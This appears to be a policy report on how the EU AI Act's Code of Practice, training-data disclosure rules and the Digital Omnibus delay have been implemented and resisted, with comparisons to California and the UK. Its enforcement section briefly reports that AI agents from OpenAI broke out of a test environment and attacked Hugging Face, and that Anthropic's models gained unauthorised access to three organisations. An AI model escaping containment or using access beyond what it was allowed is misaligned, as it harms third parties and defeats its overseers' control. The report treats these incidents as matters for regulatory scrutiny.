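At the end of April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the Code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had received the letter. The Trump administration had already threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined American technology companies.

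The Commission missed the Act's 2 May deadline for the Code and published it on 10 July, which gave companies and governments ten more weeks to lobby. Despite the American request for a pause, the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned. The final Code still included outside evaluation and the incident deadlines.

### Meta's two objections

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". In the passages that Kroet and Bloomberg Law quote, he did not identify these measures.

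The complaint about uncertainty has some basis. Signatories must use evaluation methods that are at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. This standard changes as research advances, so a method that met it in January might fall short by June. Many other duties depend on what is "appropriate" or "adequate". Signatories also accept that any reading of the Code must serve its aim of reducing systemic risk, so the AI Office could resolve an unclear clause against them. Even full adherence to the Code does not prove that a company has complied with the Act.

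But refusing to sign does not remove the uncertainty. Meta must still meet the Act's four duties, which are much vaguer than the Code and so a worse guide to what regulators expect. For example, Article 55 requires a company to report serious incidents without undue delay, while the Code specifies five days for a cybersecurity breach.

Kaplan's objection makes more sense if Meta was worried about legal exposure. A signatory that reports on the ninth day has plainly broken its commitment, while a company that hasn't signed the Code can argue that nine days was reasonable in the circumstances.

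His second objection is right about some clauses. Evaluating models is one of the four duties in Article 55, but the article does not expressly require an independent outsider to do it. Samwald and colleagues cite the article and one of the Act's recitals as the basis for their evaluation rules. The article also does not mention free access for outside researchers after release, forecasts of when a company will reach the next risk tier, or an outline of its next six months of development. The forecasts and the outline could reveal commercial plans, although the AI Office has to keep such information confidential.

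"Far beyond" is still an exaggeration. Most of the chapter consists of procedures for carrying out the four duties, and the legislators had left the practical detail to codes of practice. A company such as Meta can decline to sign if it thinks outside evaluation exceeds the law, test its models internally and argue that this satisfies Article 55.

The MEPs who negotiated the Act had complained that drafts of the Code fell short of it. They and Meta could both be partly right, because they were talking about different provisions. The Code lets companies decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk of their models. For the risks they do assess, it prescribes more procedure than the Act spells out.

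Meta had also largely announced its decision not to sign five months before the final text was published, so the final wording can't have been the whole reason for it. In early 2025 it called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper, and its top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Nemitz and Oueslati describe its position that February as an outright refusal. They suggest that American companies used their refusals to show support for the Trump administration, which is plausible but unproven.

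Meta's practice of releasing models with downloadable weights may also have contributed to its refusal. A developer can't recall a model once other people have copied it, and is less able to monitor how they use it. But the security duties end once a company has published the weights.

The refusal counts as a partial breakdown of agreement. Meta had endorsed outside testing and safety frameworks when it could decide the details, but it rejected the Code, which specified them. The breakdown is only partial because Meta had objected from an early stage, never claimed to support the Code, and remains bound by the AI Act.

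### The companies that signed

Google had raised the same objection as Meta. In their lobby papers, Google and Microsoft argued that the drafts went beyond the scope of the Act and would harm innovation. Google had also publicly cast doubt on whether it would take part, but both companies signed. OpenAI had said before the Code was published that it would sign, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

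Google, Microsoft and Meta had similar criticisms of the Code, but Google and Microsoft found it tolerable enough to sign. Both had obtained at least one of the changes they asked for, and they may have valued the promise of easier supervision more than Meta did. Their signatures weaken the claim that the Code is unworkable for a large developer, although signing is easier than complying and the AI Office could not fine anyone for another year.

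In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 companies that had signed the whole Code. By 9 September the list had fallen to 21. Eight companies, including Lawise, Accexible and Humane Technology, were no longer on it, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission gives no reason for the removals, and none of the eight is a leading developer. Meta was on neither list, nor were DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers.

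### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company with inadequate safeguards risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

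The first difficult case came almost immediately. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Officials told reporters that both companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

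By early September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, which covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen said the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). She did not name the recipients then, but in October she confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. The AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (summarised in Uuk, *The EU AI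 Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and the agents were still in testing. According to *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, from the Italian site Punto Informatico, a Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during tests but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

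The official's reading lets the AI Office take up the case, but the Act would cover a company only after its containment had failed, and the precautions that mattered were the ones it took beforehand. The Code handles this better because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out of the company's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted those terms, so the AI Office can ask whether they kept to them. But it can't use a voluntary code to extend the law, and it could not hold Meta to the same terms if one of Meta's models escaped during a test.

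Staffing is another limit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. The Commission has written to more than 30 AI companies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, so the unit has little more than one specialist for each. Axel Voss, a German MEP from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November a group of think tanks, researchers and MEPs urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removing models from the market. They also wanted officials to check companies' claims independently, because the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves.

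There is no public evidence that Meta has faced the additional inspections that non-signatories were told to expect. The two companies that Virkkunen named had both signed. Some of the 30 or more recipients must be non-signatories, since only 22 companies had signed all or part of the Code by September, but the Commission has not said whether Meta is a recipient. In a speech to the EU's scientific panel on 9 October, Virkkunen did name Meta among the companies that had lost control of AI agents. Unless the AI Office is examining Meta more closely in private, refusing to sign has so far had few consequences for the company.

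## Copyright and the disclosure of training data

xAI accepted one part of the Code of Practice and rejected the rest. On 31 July 2025 it announced that it would sign the chapter on safety and security because it "supports AI safety", but it called the copyright provisions "clearly (an) over-reach". It also complained that other requirements in the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", as Shah reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*.

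A company that must accept or reject a whole text cannot show which part it dislikes. If the Commission had offered the Code only as a package, xAI might have refused all of it, and outsiders could have mistaken a dispute about copyright for opposition to safety testing. Outsiders could also make the opposite mistake, since a company that dislikes safety testing may find it more respectable to complain about copyright.

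### The copyright policy and the opt-out

The AI Act's two copyright duties, a compliance policy and a public summary of training content, come from Article 53.

A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rightsholder has opted out, as Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) explains. A newspaper can opt out by adding to its website an instruction that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, can read. Under Article 53, an AI company's copyright policy must include a way to find and obey such instructions. According to Music Business Worldwide's *The EU AI Act’s rules on AI content labeling and training* (2026), this requirement applies to any model offered in the EU, even one trained elsewhere.

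The Code's copyright chapter turns this duty into five measures. A signatory writes a copyright policy and puts someone in charge of it. When it crawls the web, it must not bypass paywalls, and it must avoid sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent sources of piracy. It must obey the common machine-readable opt-outs. It takes steps to stop its model from reproducing protected works and gives rightsholders a contact for complaints.

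In the statement Shah quotes, xAI did not say which provisions it considered an over-reach. The measure on reproducing protected works is the easiest to challenge, because Article 53 does not expressly mention a model's output. But reproducing a protected novel can break copyright law, so a policy for complying with that law can reasonably cover output.

Rightsholders thought the chapter was too weak. In March 2025 major copyright holders said the third draft "sets the bar so low" that it gave them no meaningful help in enforcing their rights against crawlers (Fortune, 2025). Days earlier, the MEPs had protested that the same draft weakened the safety tests.

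### What companies must publish about their training data

The Act itself requires the summary, so xAI must publish one even though it rejected the copyright chapter. Developers of open-source models must publish one too, although the Act exempts them from some other duties. Companies must use the official form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

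| Type of data | What the company must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| All training data | Broad size ranges for text, images, audio and video; types of content; languages; date of the latest data | Exact sizes and the mix of sources |
| Free public datasets | Name of, and link to, each large one, meaning more than 3% of the public data of its kind | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which kinds of content | Who sold the licence, and for which works |
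| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Web pages it crawled | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages or works |
| Users' data | Whether it trained on prompts or on data from its other services, and which services | How much it used |
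| Output of other AI models | Names of any models on the market that it used, and some information about others | Technical details |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Confidential methods |

The ranges are very wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), so one company could have used 10,000 times as much text as another in the same range. Small companies may list fewer domains, either the top 5 percent or the top 1,000, whichever is lower.

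A company must publish the summary by the day it releases the model in the EU. If it later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office can check whether the company has filled in the template correctly, but it does not check whether the company used a particular book or song. A rightsholder whose website is not on the list can ask the company about it, and the Commission recommends that the company answer, although the template does not require it to.

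The form was a compromise. More than 430 organisations and individuals responded to the first consultation in 2024, and 111 commented on the later draft. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own design, recognised its categories of data in the final version but thought the Commission had "watered down" the detail. Its paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the Commission for replacing exact figures for the size and composition of datasets with approximate ranges.

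### Why a short form is expensive to fill in honestly

Filling in the form takes little work compared with training a model. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. The highest grades go to Pleias, a small French developer, and to the Swiss AI Initiative. Google has more money and staff than either, so it could also write a good summary.

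The large companies were nevertheless much slower to publish summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a search for every summary published by 12 January 2026, which found five. None came from a major provider, although the duty had applied to new models for five months and several major providers had released updated models. The AI Office could not yet impose fines, and Tech Policy Press suggested that the companies were taking advantage of this.

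Companies have two reasons to withhold details of their training data, one of which is competition. The data is "one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets", according to Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024). A developer may spend months finding out which sources improve a model, and a rival that learns the answer can skip much of that work.

Disclosing training data also carries the risk of lawsuits. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an American class action by authors. The settlement covered about 500,000 books, or about $3,000 a book. The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. The company's liability therefore depended on where it had obtained the books, the kind of fact a training-data summary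 can reveal.

The EU's fines are small compared with such sums. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million for an inadequate summary. If a frank summary added a one-in-three chance of a settlement like Anthropic's, the expected cost would be $500 million, and the company would save money by publishing a vague summary and paying the fine. This calculation probably overstates the incentive to be vague, because the AI Office can also order the company to correct the summary, and plaintiffs can find evidence in other ways, as the writers who sued Anthropic did before any company had published an EU summary.

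The companies' omissions fit the lawsuit explanation. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no summary mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the paper found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains the company had scraped. These omissions don't prove the motive, since a company protecting a trade secret would leave out the same information.

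### Too coarse or too detailed

Even a complete summary may not help an individual creator much. An illustrator whose drawings appear only on her own small website will probably not find it among the top 10 percent of domains. If a large platform also hosts her drawings, she may find the platform's name but not learn whether the AI company copied her pages. She would have to sue, or rely on the company's goodwill, to find out.

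The summaries that companies publish contain less than the template requires. By August 2026 the Dublin researchers had found 39 of them, and none listed the domains crawled. Most companies said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not specify which version. Since each version contains different pages, nobody could look up which pages the models had been trained on. Some companies, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block.

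Developers argue that even this form is too intrusive. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes a lawsuit in which xAI said that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The domain list is the developers' strongest example, because a company that had crawled 50 million domains would have to publish the names of the top 5 million, which would show a rival where most of the content came from. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that the scope of this requirement was also unclear.

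The trade-secret argument is much weaker for the other omissions. A rival gains almost nothing from learning which version of Common Crawl a company used, and a crawler that identifies itself properly leaves its name in the records of every site it visits. The template already lets companies keep their data mix and the names of their licensors secret, so trade secrecy does not fully explain why some also leave out the harmless fields.

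Companies that refused the Code's copyright chapter have not published noticeably worse summaries than companies that signed it. The Dublin researchers had found 80 summaries by early December 2026. They gave xAI, which refused the chapter, a C for both transparency and usefulness for its Grok 4.5 summary. Meta, which also refused it, got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness for Muse Spark, and Anthropic, which signed the whole Code, got the same grades for Claude Opus 5. The researchers also listed 46 models that they believed needed a summary and lacked one, many of them from signatories such as Google and IBM. That count is preliminary because a summary for one model can sometimes cover another.

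Enforcement probably contributed to the increase from five summaries to 80. In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, some of them to companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined its informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Companies had asked for more time before enforcement began, but legislators kept the August date when they postponed the high-risk rules, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

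The Commission is now considering stronger measures. In a consultation that closed on 3 November, it asked about independent audits, a central register of opt-outs, and a rebuttable presumption of use, under which a court would in some circumstances assume that a company had used a work unless the company proved otherwise. Companies would then have to consider more than fines, because being vague about their sources might make it easier for rightsholders to sue them.

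### California's AB 2013

California enacted its own disclosure law, AB 2013, in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Any developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). They include the sources or owners of the datasets, how much data they contain, whether they include intellectual property or personal information, when the developer collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

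OpenAI and Anthropic both posted disclosures under AB 2013. An illustrator may learn from them where a dataset came from and when it was collected, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). For creators, AB 2013 therefore has much the same weakness as the EU summary.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In its complaint, quoted in National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026), it said that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to its methods and that consumers care more about how well a product works than about its training data. It made three constitutional arguments:

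- Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay for property it takes. xAI argued that forced disclosure would destroy the value of its trade secrets without compensation.
- The First Amendment protects a speaker from being made to speak. xAI argued that the state was compelling it to publish information, and doing so because of the company's viewpoint.
- A law must be clear enough to follow. xAI argued that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague.

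On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued (PPC Land, 2026). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of the three arguments, according to the case summary in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

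The appeal matters for safety rules because of its First Amendment argument. The judges must decide how strictly to examine a law that makes a company disclose facts. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Bernal applied an intermediate standard, under which the state needs a valid interest in the information. California wants the most lenient test, rational basis. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, lawyers warned that a broad victory for xAI could endanger the safety disclosures that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require for frontier models. Even the intermediate standard would make such laws easier for companies to challenge. A victory on trade secrets or vagueness would probably damage them less.

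Training data disclosure laws and AI safety laws are separate, but both depend on a state's power to make a company publish information. A dispute about training data could therefore weaken safety laws that contain no copyright duties.

Supporters of AB 2013 say it is itself a safety measure. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) point out that outsiders discovered child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset only because they could inspect it. Both lawyers have an interest in the case, as their organisation filed a brief for California. CAIDP adds that removing certain data from training is probably the best protection against misuse of AI for biological or chemical weapons, and that without information about the data, nobody can check whether a company has done this. But a high-level summary would be of limited help, since a company could describe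 its scientific sources in general terms without revealing whether they included dangerous research.

Winning in court might not save the law either, because Congress could displace it, as one federal draft would have done.

### The British dispute

The British government also supported transparency in principle, then opposed a specific duty to disclose. In December 2024 it proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted works, unless the owners opted out, in return for more transparency. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, tried to secure the transparency first. Her amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other uses of data, would have made AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they used.

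The Lords backed one version of the disclosure duty by 272 votes to 125 on 12 May 2025. Two days later the House of Commons removed it by 297 votes to 168. Ministers relied on the Commons' control over public spending, since enforcing the duty would cost money. They also argued that they should settle transparency together with the rest of copyright policy. The Lords tried several more times before giving way in June. The resulting Act required the government only to assess the economic impact of its options and to report on copyright and AI within nine months. In the report, published in March 2026, ministers said they no longer had a preferred option.

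Agreement partly broke down. The government had endorsed transparency and then rejected a text that would have required it, but it had never promised to act before settling the wider copyright question.

The dispute also affected safety legislation. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed a planned AI safety bill by at least a year so that they could introduce a broader one that also covered copyright. The bill was already late. In February the paper had reported that ministers were holding it back to stay in step with the Trump administration. Adding copyright gave them another, perhaps convenient, reason for delay.

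### Cause or excuse

xAI's partial signature is the best evidence that copyright can cause resistance on its own. The company accepted the more elaborate safety chapter and refused the shorter copyright one. It then went to court over a training-data law that contains no testing duties. The non-profit source who told Corporate Europe Observatory that copyright was the fiercer fight gave a similar account of the other companies.

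Copyright explains Meta's refusal less well, because Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. It also doesn't explain why Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against the American order on cyber testing in May 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole package, including the copyright chapter, despite the lawsuits they faced. They resisted later and less openly, by publishing their summaries late and filling in fields vaguely.

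Copyright therefore seems to have added a separate cost to the European package but not to have caused most of the opposition to its safety duties. The evidence is thin, because only one leading developer signed some parts of the package and not others, and companies rarely explain their reasons in full.

The same companies' responses to safety duties with no copyright clause attached would be better evidence. If copyright was the real obstacle, they should accept duties as demanding as those in the Code. Dated lobbying papers would also help, because they could show whether a company objected to outside evaluation before anyone had drafted a copyright clause, in which case it cannot have been reacting to copyright. If a company instead offered to accept evaluation in exchange for weaker disclosure requirements, copyright probably was its concern.

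Researchers could also compare companies by their exposure to copyright lawsuits. Developers that train only on licensed or public-domain material have little to fear from such suits, so any objections they raise to safety testing must have another cause. If a court ruling or settlement removed most of the legal risk for other developers, their resistance to the combined rules should fall. If it did not, copyright was probably an excuse.

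## The Digital Omnibus: postponing rules already passed

Companies also wanted to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which have nothing to do with copyright. The rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and gave companies until December 2027 to comply.

### Duties without standards

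The Act states most high-risk duties in general terms. For example, a lender's scoring tool has to be appropriately accurate, but the Act sets no maximum error rate. Companies expected to find such details in harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

The standards were late, and national governments were slow to appoint supervisory authorities and to set up the system for approving notified bodies, the outside assessors that certify some products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives these delays as the reason for postponing the rules and adds that keeping the original date risked raising costs significantly.

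Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, its manufacturer must also apply standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements to keep that option. Without them, a firm that had always assessed its own products would have needed a notified body, and might not have found one.

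Companies could fairly complain that the standards were late, since governments had caused part of the delay. But late standards don't explain why every high-risk duty had to wait, because a company can start keeping logs or have a person review the software's decisions without waiting for a standard.

### The Commission's reversal

Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness gave critics of EU regulation much of their authority. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, wrote it for the Commission and argued that heavy regulation was holding back the continent's technology companies.

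On 3 July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. They warned that "unclear, overlapping" rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*, a Reuters report carried by Citizen Digital, names Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML among the companies that asked for a delay of years. Some national governments also wanted a pause.

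The Commission refused the next day. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) quotes its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying there was "no grace period" and "no pause", because the deadlines were in the law. The Code of Practice was not published until six days later, and IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) reports that Regnier indicated the Commission might delay implementing it until the end of the year.

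Draghi spoke about the Act again in September, and Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) described a "growing chorus" of calls for a pause. On 22 September, Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not being considered. The Commission was already gathering evidence for a package of changes to its digital laws, and on 19 November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the high-risk rules.

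Volman's wording had left room for a partial delay. Regnier's legal point was still correct, since the Commission could not suspend the deadlines itself and had to ask Parliament and the national governments to change them. But Regnier had also ruled out a grace period without qualification, and four and a half months later the Commission proposed one. The companies got less than they had asked for, because the Commission left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

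### Three versions of the law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) went through substantial changes before it became law.

| Subject | AI Act as enacted | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final regulation, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | When the Commission decides that support is ready, plus a transition period; at most 16 months late | 2 December 2027 |
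| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Same procedure, with a longer transition and a final date | 2 August 2028 |
| Link to standards | None | Start date depends on standards or other support | None |
| AI literacy | Companies must ensure that staff understand AI | Governments and the Commission encourage training | Companies must take measures to support literacy, but need not guarantee any level |
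| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Six extra months for systems already on the market | Four extra months for those systems, until 2 December 2026 |
| Smaller firms | Simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines for small and medium-sized firms | Similar relief for "small mid-caps", the next size up | Similar relief for small mid-caps |
| AI Office's powers over AI systems | Supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model | Sole supervisor of most such systems and of AI in the largest platforms and search engines; details of its powers to follow | Same role, extended to companies in the same group; powers written into the law |
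| New prohibitions | Not applicable | None | AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 |

The proposal's main idea was to link the delay to standards. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that publishing a standard would not have been enough to start the countdown to the rules taking effect, because the Commission first had to decide that companies had adequate support. This would have matched the delay to its cause, but nobody could have known the start date in advance. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the uncertain timing could make matters more complex.

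Parliament and the governments both preferred fixed dates. A company can now plan for 2 December 2027 and gains nothing if the standards bodies work slowly. But suppliers of AI for listed uses get the full 16-month delay even if the standards are ready in a year. If the standards aren't ready by December 2027, the rules will apply without them.

The legislators also restored some duties that the Commission had wanted to drop. The proposal would have moved the general duty on AI literacy from companies to governments, but the final text returned it to companies in a weaker form. Under the original Act, a company that works in a high-risk area but considers its system harmless has to register that system in a public database. The Commission wanted to abolish this requirement as a disproportionate burden, but the legislators kept it and shortened the registration form, so the public can still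 see who has claimed the exemption.

Small mid-caps gain most from the change to the fines. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and the lower of the two now applies to these firms. A firm with a turnover of €100 million previously risked a fine of up to €15 million and now risks up to €3 million.

The AI Office gained the power to enter large companies' premises, copy records, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. The proposal had left the details of these powers to later rules. The European Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work.

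Parliament's ban on "nudification" tools followed a scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban covers tools made for that purpose, and it also prohibits providers from selling a general image generator that foreseeably produces such pictures unless they have taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions.

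### Who voted for the delay

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, as MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026) reported. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in April but disagreed about AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May. The largest concession went to machinery makers, to whom most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

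The final vote on 16 June was less united, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. About 65 percent of those who took part voted yes, compared with 85 percent for the original Act. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) breaks down the result by political group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
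| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 |

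Most of the opposition therefore came from the left, while the three groups furthest to the right accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. The French delegation was unusual, with 57 of its 73 voting members abstaining. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reports that the abstainers included many of the French liberals and Socialists, whose groups mostly supported the deal.

The vote covered the whole package, so it is a poor measure of opinion on the delay. A member could have abstained because the delay was too long, because it was too short, or because the AI Office gained too much power. The Greens had little reason to welcome weaker rules, but the package also contained the new bans, and most Greens voted for it.

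The Council adopted the regulation on 29 June. This is a clear breakdown by the test set out at the start, because every national government had voted for the original Act and adopting the amendment required a qualified majority of them. The governments had endorsed specific duties with a fixed date, which they then postponed. Parliament is harder to classify because there had been an election since it passed the Act.

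### Whether the delay was justified

The best argument for delay is that a company cannot be sure it is meeting a duty that has no standard. A firm that sells software for sorting CVs, for example, has to choose which groups of applicants to compare when it tests for bias, and how large a difference between them to tolerate. If it chooses in 2026 and a standard published in 2027 prescribes another method, it may have to repeat the work. Until the standard is published, one country's authority might accept the firm's tests while another's rejects them.

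Enforcement would also have been uneven. In a country that had not appointed an authority, careful companies would have paid to comply, and no one would have inspected the companies that didn't.

The argument against a delay is that it rewards companies that did not prepare. A firm that spent €500,000 to be ready by August 2026 has gained nothing over a rival that spent nothing, and both have learned that the EU will move a deadline if enough companies miss it. They may expect another extension in 2027, as importers already got under the EU's deforestation law. Job applicants and borrowers also wait longer for the rules to protect them.

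The rule for older products makes this objection much stronger. Under the European Union's final text, the high-risk duties generally do not apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline unless its design changes significantly. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling identical ones after the deadline. The original Act contained a similar exemption, but the delay extends it to products launched during another 16 months. A hiring tool launched in November 2026 would have had to comply under the old date but can now remain exempt for years. Many tools will probably lose the exemption as their makers update them, and those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

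The EU could also have kept the date and postponed the fines, as the original Act did for general-purpose models. Companies would then have had to make a reasonable attempt to comply, without risking a penalty for guessing wrong. The European Commission did not compare such choices. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no options worth testing in a formal impact assessment, although it offered an early estimate of the savings.

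The new ban on sexual images further weakens the argument about standards. The regulation lists example precautions, such as filters and training a model to refuse requests, but providers have to judge for themselves which precautions are "reasonable and adequate", and they got little more than four months to do so. Legislators accepted a vague duty and a short deadline when they considered the harm urgent enough.

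It was reasonable to delay the duties that depend on standards or notified bodies, but the delay is much harder to justify for record-keeping and human oversight, because companies could have begun both in some form on the original date.

### Why the duties on general-purpose models survived

The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule, a month after the executives had asked for a pause, and the Omnibus did not change the date for enforcing them.

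Timing helped protect these duties, because they already applied when the Commission made its proposal. Companies had begun to comply, and a pause would have meant suspending a law in force. But the legislators weakened the duty to ensure AI literacy even though it had applied since February 2025.

Guidance probably mattered more. After July 2025, model providers had the Code of Practice and the official template for describing their training data, so they could no longer argue that they hadn't been told how to comply. They also had a single supervisor, the AI Office, while suppliers of high-risk systems depended on authorities in 27 countries.

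The number and location of the affected companies may also have mattered. Few companies build general-purpose models, and many of the largest are American. The high-risk rules affect banks, employers and manufacturers in every member state, so every government had domestic companies that would benefit from a delay. The literacy duty, which bound almost any business using AI, fits this explanation too. The high-risk rules lacked guidance and companies also lobbied against them, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate.

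Alarm about the most powerful models cannot be the whole explanation, because Parliament and the Council had both approved the final text before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The Omnibus did remove one power over model providers, as the Commission itself had suggested. The Commission can no longer give the Code of Practice general validity, which would extend it to companies that refused to sign, such as Meta.

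### Colorado's AI Act

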